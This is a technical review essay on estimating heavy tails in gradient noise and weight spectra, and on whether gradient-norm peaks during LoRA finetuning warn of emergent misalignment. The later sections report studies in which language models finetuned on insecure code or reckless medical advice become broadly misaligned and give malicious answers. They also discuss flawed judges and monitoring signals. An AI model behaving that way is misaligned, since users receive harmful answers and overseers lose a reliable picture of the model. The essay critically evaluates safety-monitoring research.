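Gradient noise is usually treated as Gaussian because a batch gradient is an average over examples, and averages of many independent values with finite variance are approximately Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, questioned the assumption of finite variance. Without it, sums of independent values approach a Lévy-stable distribution, which has a tail index between 0 and 2 and is Gaussian when the index equals 2.

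They, and later Tan and colleagues, wanted to explain why SGD tends to end in wide minima. Weak Gaussian noise has to push the weights up the side of a valley, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the valley's depth. Stable noise makes occasional large jumps, so the escape time depends on the valley's width instead.

To estimate a, they split the training set into batches, computed the noise vector for each batch at the current weights, and joined all the vectors into one long list. They then cut the list into groups of K₁ values. If X is a single value and Y is the sum of a group, stable noise makes Y typically K₁^(1/a) times as large as X, so the estimate â comes from

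1/â = (mean of ln|Y| − mean of ln|X|) / ln K₁

On CIFAR-10, the estimates were 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for AlexNets large enough to perform well. Batch size made little difference. In almost all experiments, the estimate fell quickly early in training, and when it reached its lowest point, accuracy dropped suddenly and then recovered. In a nine-layer network, this happened around iteration 1,000.

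### Correlated Gaussian noise can give the same estimate

The estimator measures how fast sums grow as they include more terms. Infinite variance makes them grow faster than √K₁, but so does positive correlation. Suppose that every value is Gaussian with the same variance, that noise in the same row of m weights has correlation c, and that different rows are independent. The formula then gives

1/â = ½ + ln[1 + (m − 1)c] / (2 ln K₁)

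A network with a million weights and 100 batches gives a list of 100 million values. Şimşekli and colleagues set K₁ near the square root of the list's length, here 10,000. With rows of 512 weights and a correlation of 0.5, â is 1.25 even though the data has no heavy tails. ReLU networks should have positive correlations within rows, for the reason given earlier for the Hurst exponent.

Differences in scale have a similar effect. If the noise in different weights is independent and Gaussian, and the logarithms of its standard deviations are also Gaussian, with standard deviation s, then 1/â = ½ + s²/ln K₁, provided each group contains the full range of scales. With s = 1.5, â is 1.34. Changing the batch size multiplies all the variances by the same factor, which cancels out of both formulas. Correlation and unequal scales would therefore also explain why the estimates hardly depended on batch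 size.

The early fall in â may be a real event in training, but it could also mean that the gradients of neighbouring weights became more alike, with no change in their tails. The fall would also be awkward to use as a warning signal, because each reading requires a gradient for every batch in the training set, and one can identify the lowest point only after the estimate has started to rise.

Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that the estimator is valid only for data already known to follow a stable distribution, and that it wrongly assumes independent, identically distributed coordinates. They paused training every 100 iterations, drew 1,000 batches at the current weights, projected the noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions, and applied two normality tests to each direction. In ResNet18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout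 training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32.

The result for large batches is strong evidence against infinite variance. Averaging independent values from a stable distribution preserves the tail index, so if the noise in batches of 32 had infinite variance, the noise in batches of 4,096 would too. The tests are less informative about individual weights, because each random direction combines the noise from all the weights, and the combination can look Gaussian when the noise in individual weights does not. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also reports that the Shapiro-Wilk test, one of the two that Panigrahi and colleagues used, accepted some samples of identical values as Gaussian. Inactive ReLU units can produce such samples.

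A finite training set has finitely many possible batches, so at fixed weights the gradient noise is bounded and cannot have infinite variance. A stable distribution can at most be a good approximation over the range of values that occur.

### How to fit and test a power law

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard procedure. Like the earlier comparison of short-memory and long-memory models, it tests whether a rival model explains the data as well as a power law does, but it uses the distribution of values and ignores their order.

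1. **Estimate the exponent.** Take the n values above a threshold x_min and compute the maximum-likelihood estimate, α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x/x_min).
2. **Choose the threshold.** Repeat the first step for many thresholds. For each one, find the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. Keep the threshold with the smallest distance.
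3. **Test the fit.** Generate artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resample the real data below it. Fit each one from scratch, threshold included, and compute its KS distance. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger distance than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets make p accurate to 0.01.
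4. **Compare alternatives.** Fit a lognormal, an exponential and other candidates to the same tail, and add up the differences in log-likelihood. The sign of the total shows which model fits better, and a further test shows whether the total is far enough from zero to trust. A power law with an exponential cut-off includes the pure power law as a special case, so it never fits worse and needs a modified test.

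The standard error of the exponent α is approximately (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of tail values. With 100 tail values and an exponent of 2.5, it is 1.5/10 = 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 2.8. Halving the error takes four times as many values. The formula assumes that the values are independent, that the tail follows a power law and that the threshold where the tail begins is correct. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 tail values to locate the threshold well.

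A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence because other distributions look almost as straight. The local exponent of a lognormal density is

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

For a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the local power-law exponent of the density rises from 1.60 at x = 15 to 2.18 at x = 150. This gradual bend is hard to see in 100 scattered points. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 values from this lognormal, 100 from a power law and 100 from an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law for any of the three.

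Estimating the exponent by fitting a line to a log-log histogram biases the result. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen generated 10,000 values with a true exponent of 2.5 and repeated this 50 times. The line fits gave an average exponent of 1.59, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had thought followed power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the case for a power law over all the alternatives was convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The team could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law failed there too.

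### Variation across weights and across batches

*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2023) explained much of the disagreement about gradient noise by separating two kinds of variation that Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled. Xie and colleagues held the weights fixed, computed gradients for many batches, and arranged them in a matrix with one row per weight and one column per batch. Each column shows how gradients differ between weights on the same batch, while each row shows how one weight's gradient varies between batches, which is the noise caused by random batches.

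The table gives the results for trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. A pass means only that the test did not reject the distribution.

| Network | Variation tested | Passed power-law test | Passed Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Across weights | 69.2% | 0% |
| LeNet | Across batches | 0% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Across weights | 82.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Across batches | 1.4% | 93.5% |

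Xie and colleagues' power-law test was too lenient. For LeNet, it used the 1,000 largest values and accepted KS distances up to 0.043, the 5% cut-off for a distribution fixed in advance. Fitting the exponent to the same data makes the distances smaller, so the cut-off has to be smaller too. Goldstein and colleagues give 0.0216 for 1,000 whole-number values. For continuous values the cut-off is about 0.034, because the logarithm of x/x_min is exponentially distributed when x follows a power law, and the known cut-offs for a fitted exponential apply. The average distance across LeNet's weights was 0.038, above this cut-off. ResNet-18's average distance was 0.072, below the corrected cut-off of about 0.077 for 200 values. Xie and colleagues did not compare the power law with a lognormal or any other alternative.

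The evidence on batches is also limited. Each Gaussian test used only 100 values, too few to detect a moderately heavy tail reliably. For ResNet-18 there were only 200 gradients per weight, and the cut-off implies that the power-law test used all 200, so it could not isolate the tail. The effect of batch size is more persuasive. In an untrained LeNet on handwritten digits, the share of weights that passed the Gaussian test rose from 12.6% with single examples to 50.9% with batches of 30 and 75.5% with batches of 1,000. Noise with finite variance should behave this way. About a quarter of the weights still failed with batches of 1,000, and almost none passed the power-law test at any batch size, so some of the noise fits neither distribution.

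Xie and colleagues attribute the heavy tail across weights to the covariance matrix of the gradients, whose largest eigenvalues also fall roughly as a power of their rank. This pattern is weak evidence of what the network has learned. In LeNet, the exponent was 1.30 after training on correct labels, 1.45 with 40% of the labels corrupted and 1.37 with entirely random labels.

Recent papers still use the pooled estimator. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applies it to language-model pretraining and includes plots comparing the noise in sampled weights with a Gaussian. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports values of 1.18 to 1.27 for one type of weight matrix in a language model with 287 million parameters, but accurately describes them as only a "descriptive tail-index estimate" for pooled coordinates. An optimizer that handles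 rare large gradients well can be useful whether or not their variance is infinite.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines variation between batches by measuring the length of the gradient error in batches of four examples during finetuning. It compares the histogram of these lengths with draws from a fitted stable model. The model has infinite variance whatever its fitted parameters, and the comparison discards draws outside a chosen interval. Similar histograms therefore don't provide evidence about the extreme tail, where finite and infinite variance differ.

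*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tested the prediction claim outside training. It examined whether the tail index of toxicity scores distinguishes four language models better than the mean and the size of the tail do. The study fixed a five-stage protocol in advance and concluded that tail shape added nothing. Both families of toxicity scorers failed before the stage that compares tail shapes, so the index was never reliable enough to compare.

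### WeightWatcher's exponent

WeightWatcher, a tool based on work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, fits power laws to a network's weights instead of its gradients. For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, it computes the M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N and fits a truncated power law with exponent α to the largest ones. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) defines a weighted version for the whole network, the average of each layer's α times the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue.

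α is attractive because it can be computed from the weights alone, without training or test data. According to *SETOL* (2025), a theory of the method, smaller values tend to indicate better models as long as α is between 2 and 6. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives a narrower healthy range of 2 to 4, with overfitting below it and undertraining above it, so a layer with α = 5 would count as undertrained there but still fall within the *SETOL* range.

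SETOL treats α = 2 as a critical value on the grounds that the variance of the eigenvalues is infinite below it. But for a power-law density, the variance is infinite below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. An actual layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so their mean and variance are always finite.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested the scaling claim on networks that included AlexNet and two versions of VGG. Most of the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant) matched those of a random matrix, and only the largest showed signs of learning. They estimated the tail exponent at different points along the spectrum. If there were a power law, the estimate would stay constant over some stretch. It had no such stretch in the second hidden layer of a network with 512 units per layer, although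 the layer's log-log plot did not make this obvious. Most of the other networks showed no power law either, and goodness-of-fit tests gave the same result.

Layers of this size also provide little data. The top tenth of 512 eigenvalues is 51 values, so an exponent of 3 would have a standard error of 0.28 if the values were independent. They aren't, because eigenvalues of random matrices repel one another, and Thamm and colleagues found the same regular spacing after training. The third step of the standard procedure uses independent artificial values, which fluctuate more than such eigenvalues do, so it is probably too lenient for a spectrum. Simulating whole matrices would be better.

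Some controlled evidence supports the prediction claim. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with 21 levels of label noise, from none to entirely random labels, and three seeds at each level. The exponent of one middle layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984 on noise levels left out of the fit, while the best measure based on the size of the weights reached 0.149. Loftus then kept the labels correct and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay over 180 configurations. The exponent's R² fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 of the overall weight norm. Accuracy ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6% in this experiment, which made prediction harder for every measure.

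In the first experiment, only the amount of label noise varied, so any quantity that changes steadily with noise would have predicted accuracy with a high R². Loftus compared the exponent with other summaries of the weights but not with training loss, which training already computes. The choice of layer came from earlier runs with the same network and data. In ResNet-18, the best predictor was the effective rank rather than the exponent. In a typical network, the exponent ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 depending on how many eigenvalues the fit included. This is harmless if every run uses the same rule for choosing that number, but it makes fixed ranges such as 2 to 4 hard to apply across studies.

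Defenders of the method can answer the result on hyperparameters. Loftus notes that Martin and Mahoney had already distinguished measures of a spectrum's shape, such as α, from measures of its scale, such as norms. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly changes the scale, so a shape measure should not be expected to track those changes. The weighted version of α includes the largest eigenvalue, so it also depends on scale. This reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone monitoring a run has to know in advance whether to expect a problem with shape or scale.

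*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses WeightWatcher to look for a loss of generalization late in training. It measures how far each layer's spectrum departs from that of a matrix with independent random entries. A departure is evidence that the layer has learned something, but not that its spectrum follows a power law rather than a lognormal. SETOL can't establish whether small exponents predict better models, because it assumes that the two are linked.

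Even if the power law is false, the exponent could still be useful as a repeatable measure of how strongly a few directions dominate a layer. Loftus's results support using it to detect corrupted labels. Harmful finetuning data differs because a dataset of insecure code can be consistent, and a network can learn it without memorizing random labels.

### A truthfulness transition inferred from model sizes

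*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) uses exponents to argue that the truthfulness of language models changes with their size. The paper compares 63 base models from 16 families on HellaSwag, which Amin uses as a measure of reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989. In larger models from several other families, the correlation was positive. Amin describes this as a phase transition that is not visible in training loss and occurs at a critical size that differs between families. The estimated critical size for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

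If one score rises steadily with model size and the other falls steadily, their correlation across eight models can easily be near −1, whether or not one affects the other. Amin's permutation test gives p = 0.00004, but shuffling the scores also destroys their trends with size, so the test rejects only the hypothesis that the scores have no association. When Amin divides both scores by model width, the correlation becomes positive, but Amin acknowledges that dividing both by the same growing number can produce this by itself.

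Amin describes the gradient norm as independent confirmation. In six Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it grew approximately as the loss to the power 3.5, with r = 0.93. If r refers to the logarithms, as is usual for a power law, the 95% interval for the exponent is about 1.6 to 5.4. The data also cover a very narrow range. On held-out text, the gradient norm was 89.4 in the smallest model and 21.7 in the largest. Under this law, that 4.1-fold difference corresponds to only a 1.5-fold difference in loss.

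Amin reports a second formula for the same data: the gradient norm is proportional to exp(−C/L), where L is the loss. Over a factor of 1.5 in loss, a power law with exponent 3.5 and an exponential matched to it at the midpoint differ by less than 8%. One of the six models deviates from the power law by 37%, so these data cannot distinguish the two forms. Amin then gives C three different values, for models below, at and above the transition. If each value has its own constant of proportionality, the formula has six parameters for six models, and the tenfold jump in C at the transition is weak evidence.

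The deviating model, Pythia-1B, has a gradient norm 37% below the trend. Amin interprets the dip as a sign of the transition but says it is partly architectural, because Pythia-1B has 16 layers and its neighbours have 24. With only one model of that shape, the fit cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Amin also places the dip "exactly within the predicted transition region", but one billion parameters is well below the interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion for Pythia's critical size. The supposed recovery is a rise of only 7%, from 20.2 at 1B to 21.7 at 2.8B, and it also happens below that interval.

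To show that the dip is more than an effect of layer count, Amin cites OPT-1.3B, BLOOM-1.1B and OLMo-1B, three models of about the same size from other families. This evidence consists of benchmark scores, so it doesn't explain the gradient dip. TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1% between OLMo's 1B and 7B models while HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points, which Amin takes as confirmation that OLMo sits on the predicted boundary. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Amin had used OLMo's own scores to set the boundary. A direct test of the gradient claim would measure gradient norms in several families and include models of about one billion parameters that differ only in how they divide those parameters between depth and width.

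## The gradient-norm peak as a warning of emergent misalignment

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. The training program already computes the gradient at every step, so recording its norm takes almost no extra compute. This indicator comes with no scaling claim, so only the prediction claim needs checking. In 2025, Turner and colleagues finetuned language models on bad medical advice and linked a peak in the gradient norm to the onset of emergent misalignment. If such a peak reliably preceded the onset, a laboratory could stop a run before the model became misaligned.

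### Finetuning through a rank-1 adapter

Turner and colleagues used a very small version of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains an addition to them, the adapter. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ:

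W′ = W + γ·b·aᵀ

For an input x, the adapter computes the number a·x and adds (a·x)γb to the layer's output. With a single rank-1 adapter, finetuning can change the model only by changing this layer's output along the direction of b. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training starts with a random a and b = 0, so the finetuned model is at first identical to the original.

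Because the adapter had so few parameters, Turner and colleagues could also track changes in the direction its vectors moved. At each step t, they took the cosine of the angle between v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t), where v is a or b. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. They interpreted a peak in this cosine as a sign of an abrupt transition.

A harmless run could produce the same signal. If v has stopped travelling and fluctuates around a fixed point, the expected cosine is about ½, provided that its values at steps t − 5, t and t + 5 are independent. The measure therefore rises from near −1 to about ½ when an adapter settles, whatever the adapter has learned.

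### The timing in one run

In one 397-step run of Qwen2.5-14B, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the gradient norm peaked at step 59, the change in the model's full output distribution at step 83, and the change in its alignment score at step 97. The gradient norm peaked 38 steps before the change in alignment score did, a lead of about 10% of the run.

The usable warning would have been shorter than 38 steps. Alignment changed most at step 97, but some misaligned answers probably appeared before that. A monitor also can't detect a peak until the norm has clearly fallen.

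To find these dates, Arnold and Lörch used a statistical dissimilarity measure, which compares the model's answers on either side of a candidate step. For two distributions P and Q, one measure of this kind is

D = ½ Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / [P(x) + Q(x)], summed over all possible answers x.

The dissimilarity is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The same comparison works for a score computed from the answers, such as an alignment score from a judge (a second language model that grades them). Scoring discards information, so the dissimilarity of the scores can't exceed that of the full answers. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the total change that the score captures.

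The share for alignment was about 3%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch also found that alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

A share of 3% can still be dangerous. Suppose no answers are misaligned before the change and a fraction q are misaligned after it. With a yes-or-no label, the measure above gives D = q/(2 − q). If the model's style has changed so much that every answer can be identified as coming from before or after the change, the full dissimilarity is 1. A 3% share then means D = 0.03, so q is about 6%, the rate above which Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous.

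Nearly all of the measured change was something other than alignment. This is a bigger problem for the gradient norm because the norm responds to everything the model is learning. Harmless data that changed the model's style as much might produce the same peak.

A single run can refute the claim that the gradient-norm peak and the change in behaviour always coincide, but it can't show how often the peak comes first. If the peak comes first in the only run observed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of that order is only 5%. Raising the bound to 90% would take 29 independent runs, with the peak first in all of them. A single harmful run also provides no information about false alarms.

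Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment in Arnold and Lörch's run degraded "at 97% of training", and contrast this with what they describe as earlier onsets in their own models. Step 97 of 397 is 24% of training, so they seem to have read a step number as a percentage. Their own models were on average still safe about halfway through training, so they degraded later than Arnold and Lörch's.

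### A partial replication without the peak

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set out to recreate Turner and colleagues' setup and then alternate between harmful and harmless data. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training had three phases of about 700 steps each, in the order risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe. They tried both a single rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256 and rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices with a scaling factor of 64.

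To measure behaviour, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. GPT-4o mini graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Risky data made the models misaligned with both kinds of adapter, but the gradient norm had no clear peak except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues call spurious. It also spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, where the data switched from risky to safe and back. An alarm based on spikes would have gone off at the first switch, when the model was about to become less misaligned.

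The adapter's direction was no more informative. The rank-1 adapter turned suddenly near step 200 of the first risky phase, but misalignment did not change at that point, and the two later phases had no matching turn. The cosine rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the data were risky or safe.

These results weaken the case for the gradient peak as a general warning. They don't refute the original observation, because the gradient plot comes from rank-32 adapters trained on financial advice rather than a rank-1 adapter trained on medical advice. Rao and colleagues also compare the turning of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs. They do not state how many seeds they used.

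The timing of the behavioural tests is another limitation. The program saved a checkpoint every five steps, and Rao and colleagues say they tested every 25th checkpoint. Taken literally, that means one test every 125 steps, which is too infrequent to detect a lead of 38 steps. However, they also report a result from step 5.

Rao and colleagues' most useful finding is that realigned models' resistance to risky data depended on response length. At first, misaligned models recovered after only 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned through a second round of risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky data could misalign a realigned model again.

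Answer length may also have affected the gradient norm, which was lower in the safe phase than in the risky ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that the norm was higher in the risky phases because the model resists misalignment and therefore needs larger updates. But if the training code averages the loss over the words of an answer, longer answers also lower the norm by making the gradient less noisy. The paper does not state whether the gradient plot was made before or after the correction for length.

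*Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful finetuning, provides independent evidence that harmful examples can have larger gradients. It measured the gradient norm of individual examples just before finetuning began. Harmful examples had larger norms than benign ones in models with standard safety training, but smaller norms in models given the paper's own safety training. This is a difference in level rather than a peak, and its sign depends on the model's earlier safety training. A fixed threshold on the gradient norm would therefore not carry over between models.

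### Onset varies with the model, the data and the seed

Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They trained each open model with two random seeds and compared it with a copy trained on secure code to control for damage from finetuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with only one seed.

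Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the cut-off for statistical significance. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had p = 0.051 with one seed and p < 0.001 with the other. But the onset also varied, measured as the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly worse than its secure-code copy. For Qwen3-235B this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8 with both. A lead measured in one run of one model could therefore easily be half or double that in the next.

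*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that, on insecure code, misalignment came after the models had mostly learned the task. At the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, so stopping there would avoid the misalignment and lose little of the skill. However, the test for a safe checkpoint is lenient, because noisy data can keep a difference from reaching significance.

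By contrast, all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and stopping early never avoided this without losing more than a tenth of the task. They suggest that medical advice is closer in meaning to their test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Turner and colleagues also found their gradient peak using medical data. On such data, models learn the task and become misaligned at around the same time, so almost any sign of learning will appear near the onset of misalignment.

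In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) dated onsets more finely by testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps. They trained it on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly corrupted and a strongly corrupted version. Malicious answers appeared at steps 14 to 16 on the corrupted medical data and at steps 160 to 186 on the corrupted mathematical data, while scores stayed near zero on the normal data. An alarm 20 steps into a run would therefore come too late on the corrupted medical data, but at least 140 steps before onset on the corrupted mathematical data.

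They propose a different warning sign, a rise in made-up facts. In the medical runs, this rise led malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. The first malicious answers had already appeared by step 16, so the lead must be measured to a later point on the curves. In the mathematical runs, the score for made-up facts rose above 60 while malicious behaviour stayed below 0.75%, so the same alarm would have been false or nearly false there.

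The optimizer's settings also affect misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the shape of the learning-rate schedule instead. None of the 29 schedules they tried on one model and one dataset gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In their runs on narrow harmful datasets, answers were generally more harmful when training loss was lower.

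These two results are compatible, because a run that stops early or learns slowly usually ends with a higher loss. The second also explains why signs of learning can be mistaken for a warning of misalignment. If every run in a study uses harmful data, the models that have learned more are also more misaligned, so any measure of learning will correlate with misalignment. That correlation doesn't show how the measure behaves on harmless runs, where models learn just as much.

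### Whether any learning produces the peak

The gradient-norm peak may be a property of the adapter. Because b starts at zero, an adapter might show a peak whenever it learns anything, harmful or not. No one has yet tested this hypothesis with a matched harmless run, but there are theoretical reasons to take it seriously.

The gradient for a is proportional to b, so it is zero at the start. The gradient for b is proportional to a. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that if a is also small, both gradients can stay small for many steps. In *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) show that the point where a and b are both zero is stationary for any loss function, so gradient descent would never leave it. In practice the adapter starts nearby and escapes. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) found that the size of B grew rapidly from small values during training.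 Once the adapter has learned the task, its gradient shrinks again.

The simplest model of this has one number for a, one for b, and the loss ½(s − ab)², where s is the change that the data call for. The squared gradient norm is

(s − ab)²·(a² + b²)

As the adapter learns, the first factor shrinks and the second grows. If the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant during training. If a also starts small, a² + b² is soon close to 2ab. With p = ab, the squared norm is then about 2p(s − p)², which is largest at p = s/3.

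The gradient norm therefore peaks when the adapter has learned a third of the change, and the loss is then four-ninths of its starting value. If s = 1 and a starts at 0.01, the norm rises from 0.01 to 0.54 before it falls towards zero. The calculation is the same whether s stands for good or bad medical advice.

The number of steps to the peak is about

ln(2s/a₀²) / (2ηs)

where a₀ is the starting value of a. A higher learning rate η or a larger change brings the peak forward. In this model, the peak is also the moment when the loss falls fastest, because under very small steps the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm. The peak then contains no information that the loss curve lacks, and training loss is already known to be a poor indicator of misalignment. Real training has noisy gradients and usually an adaptive optimizer, so there the equality holds only roughly.

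The model predicts a peak only when a₀² is less than about 0.41s. If a starts larger than that, the norm only falls. This could explain why Rao and colleagues saw no clear early peak, although their rank-32 adapters presumably also started with B at zero. The hypothesis could also be wrong. A one-number model can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a real adapter has thousands of entries, and training has to find the right direction as well as the right size.

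*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version with full matrices. It proves that, for a simple kind of task and small initial weights, the adapter first grows while turning towards the direction it needs, and then converges. Smaller initial weights make the turning phase longer. The turning of the adapter, which is Turner and colleagues' other sign, could therefore also be ordinary learning.

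The hypothesis fits the medical result. If the gradient peaks when the adapter has learned about a third of the task, and misalignment on medical data appears at 38.6% of task progress on average, the peak will tend to come shortly before misalignment even if it only tracks learning. On insecure code, where misalignment appears at about 93%, the peak would come much earlier than misalignment. Measuring how far the peak precedes misalignment on both kinds of data would be an easy test of the hypothesis, though the model's "third" is not the same quantity as Schreiber and Goldstein's measure of task progress.

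Looking for a peak in a harmless run would be a more direct test. *LoRA-DA* (2025) plots the gradient norm for finetuning on school mathematics, but it compares how stable the norms were under different starting values and does not mention a peak. Park and colleagues trained on normal data and tested the model's behaviour at every second step, but did not report gradient norms.

Rao and colleagues may already have the necessary data. Some of their runs train a fresh adapter on safe answers, then risky ones, then safe ones again. The first phase uses the same questions as the risky-first runs, so it is a matched benign control for them, but the paper plots the gradient norm only for the risky-first order. If the safe first phase of a rank-1 run had a peak of similar height and timing, the peak would be useless as an alarm in that setup. If only the risky phase had one, the hypothesis would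 be wrong for that setup, and the peak would be worth studying with many seeds.

Harmless finetuning can also produce sudden changes in a model's outputs. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained five models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt", in ten hand-picked sentences. Their measure of this preference jumped sharply in some runs, as if the model had gone through a phase transition. The jumps persisted when the vectors that represent words were held fixed, and they attribute the jumps to the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities.

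The softmax can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the score of one word relative to its rival rises by 0.1 per step, from −4 to 4. Its probability goes from 2% to 98% over 80 steps, but from 25% to 75% in only 22 of them. A sudden change in the layers below could also make the probabilities jump, so freezing the word vectors does not prove that the softmax is the whole explanation. Still, a sharp onset of misalignment is weak evidence of a sharp change in training. It is also weak support for borrowing other warning signs from physics, such as the critical slowing down that precedes some phase transitions.

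### Unstable behavioural labels

To test a warning, researchers must determine whether and when a model became misaligned, and their answer depends on the questions they ask it. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the eight questions in common use came from Betley and colleagues, who picked them after seeing which gave interesting answers. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on these questions, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models was 32 points for "What is your wish?" and 2 points for a question about a husband. Format matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found that models usually gave less aligned answers to plain questions than to the same questions in a template.

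The dataset doesn't determine the label either. In principle, "evil numbers", a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, can induce emergent misalignment, but *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports none from it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, finetuned models on harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on a taste for toilet humour. Both rates are higher than the 4.01% found in one earlier study of deliberately insecure code.

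Either harmless data can cause real misalignment, or the usual test misclassifies odd answers as harmful. Either way, a study that labels runs by their data will mislabel some of them. If a gradient alarm went off in the aesthetic-taste run, it would count as false under a label based on the dataset, but would just miss counting as correct under Nghiem and colleagues' 6% threshold.

Judges also make mistakes, which matter most near the onset of misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its judge's labels with human labels on 320 answers. The judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 98.9% of the others. If the true misalignment rate were 1%, the judge would correctly flag about 0.85% of all answers and wrongly flag 1.09%, so more than half of its flags would be false. At a true rate of 6%, missed cases and false flags would nearly cancel, and the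 measured rate would be 6.1%.

That judge performed well by current standards. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 answers and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared judges with people separately for each kind of misbehaviour. For made-up facts, one judge had a kappa of 0.706, but the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.90, which is consistent with anything from moderate to excellent agreement.

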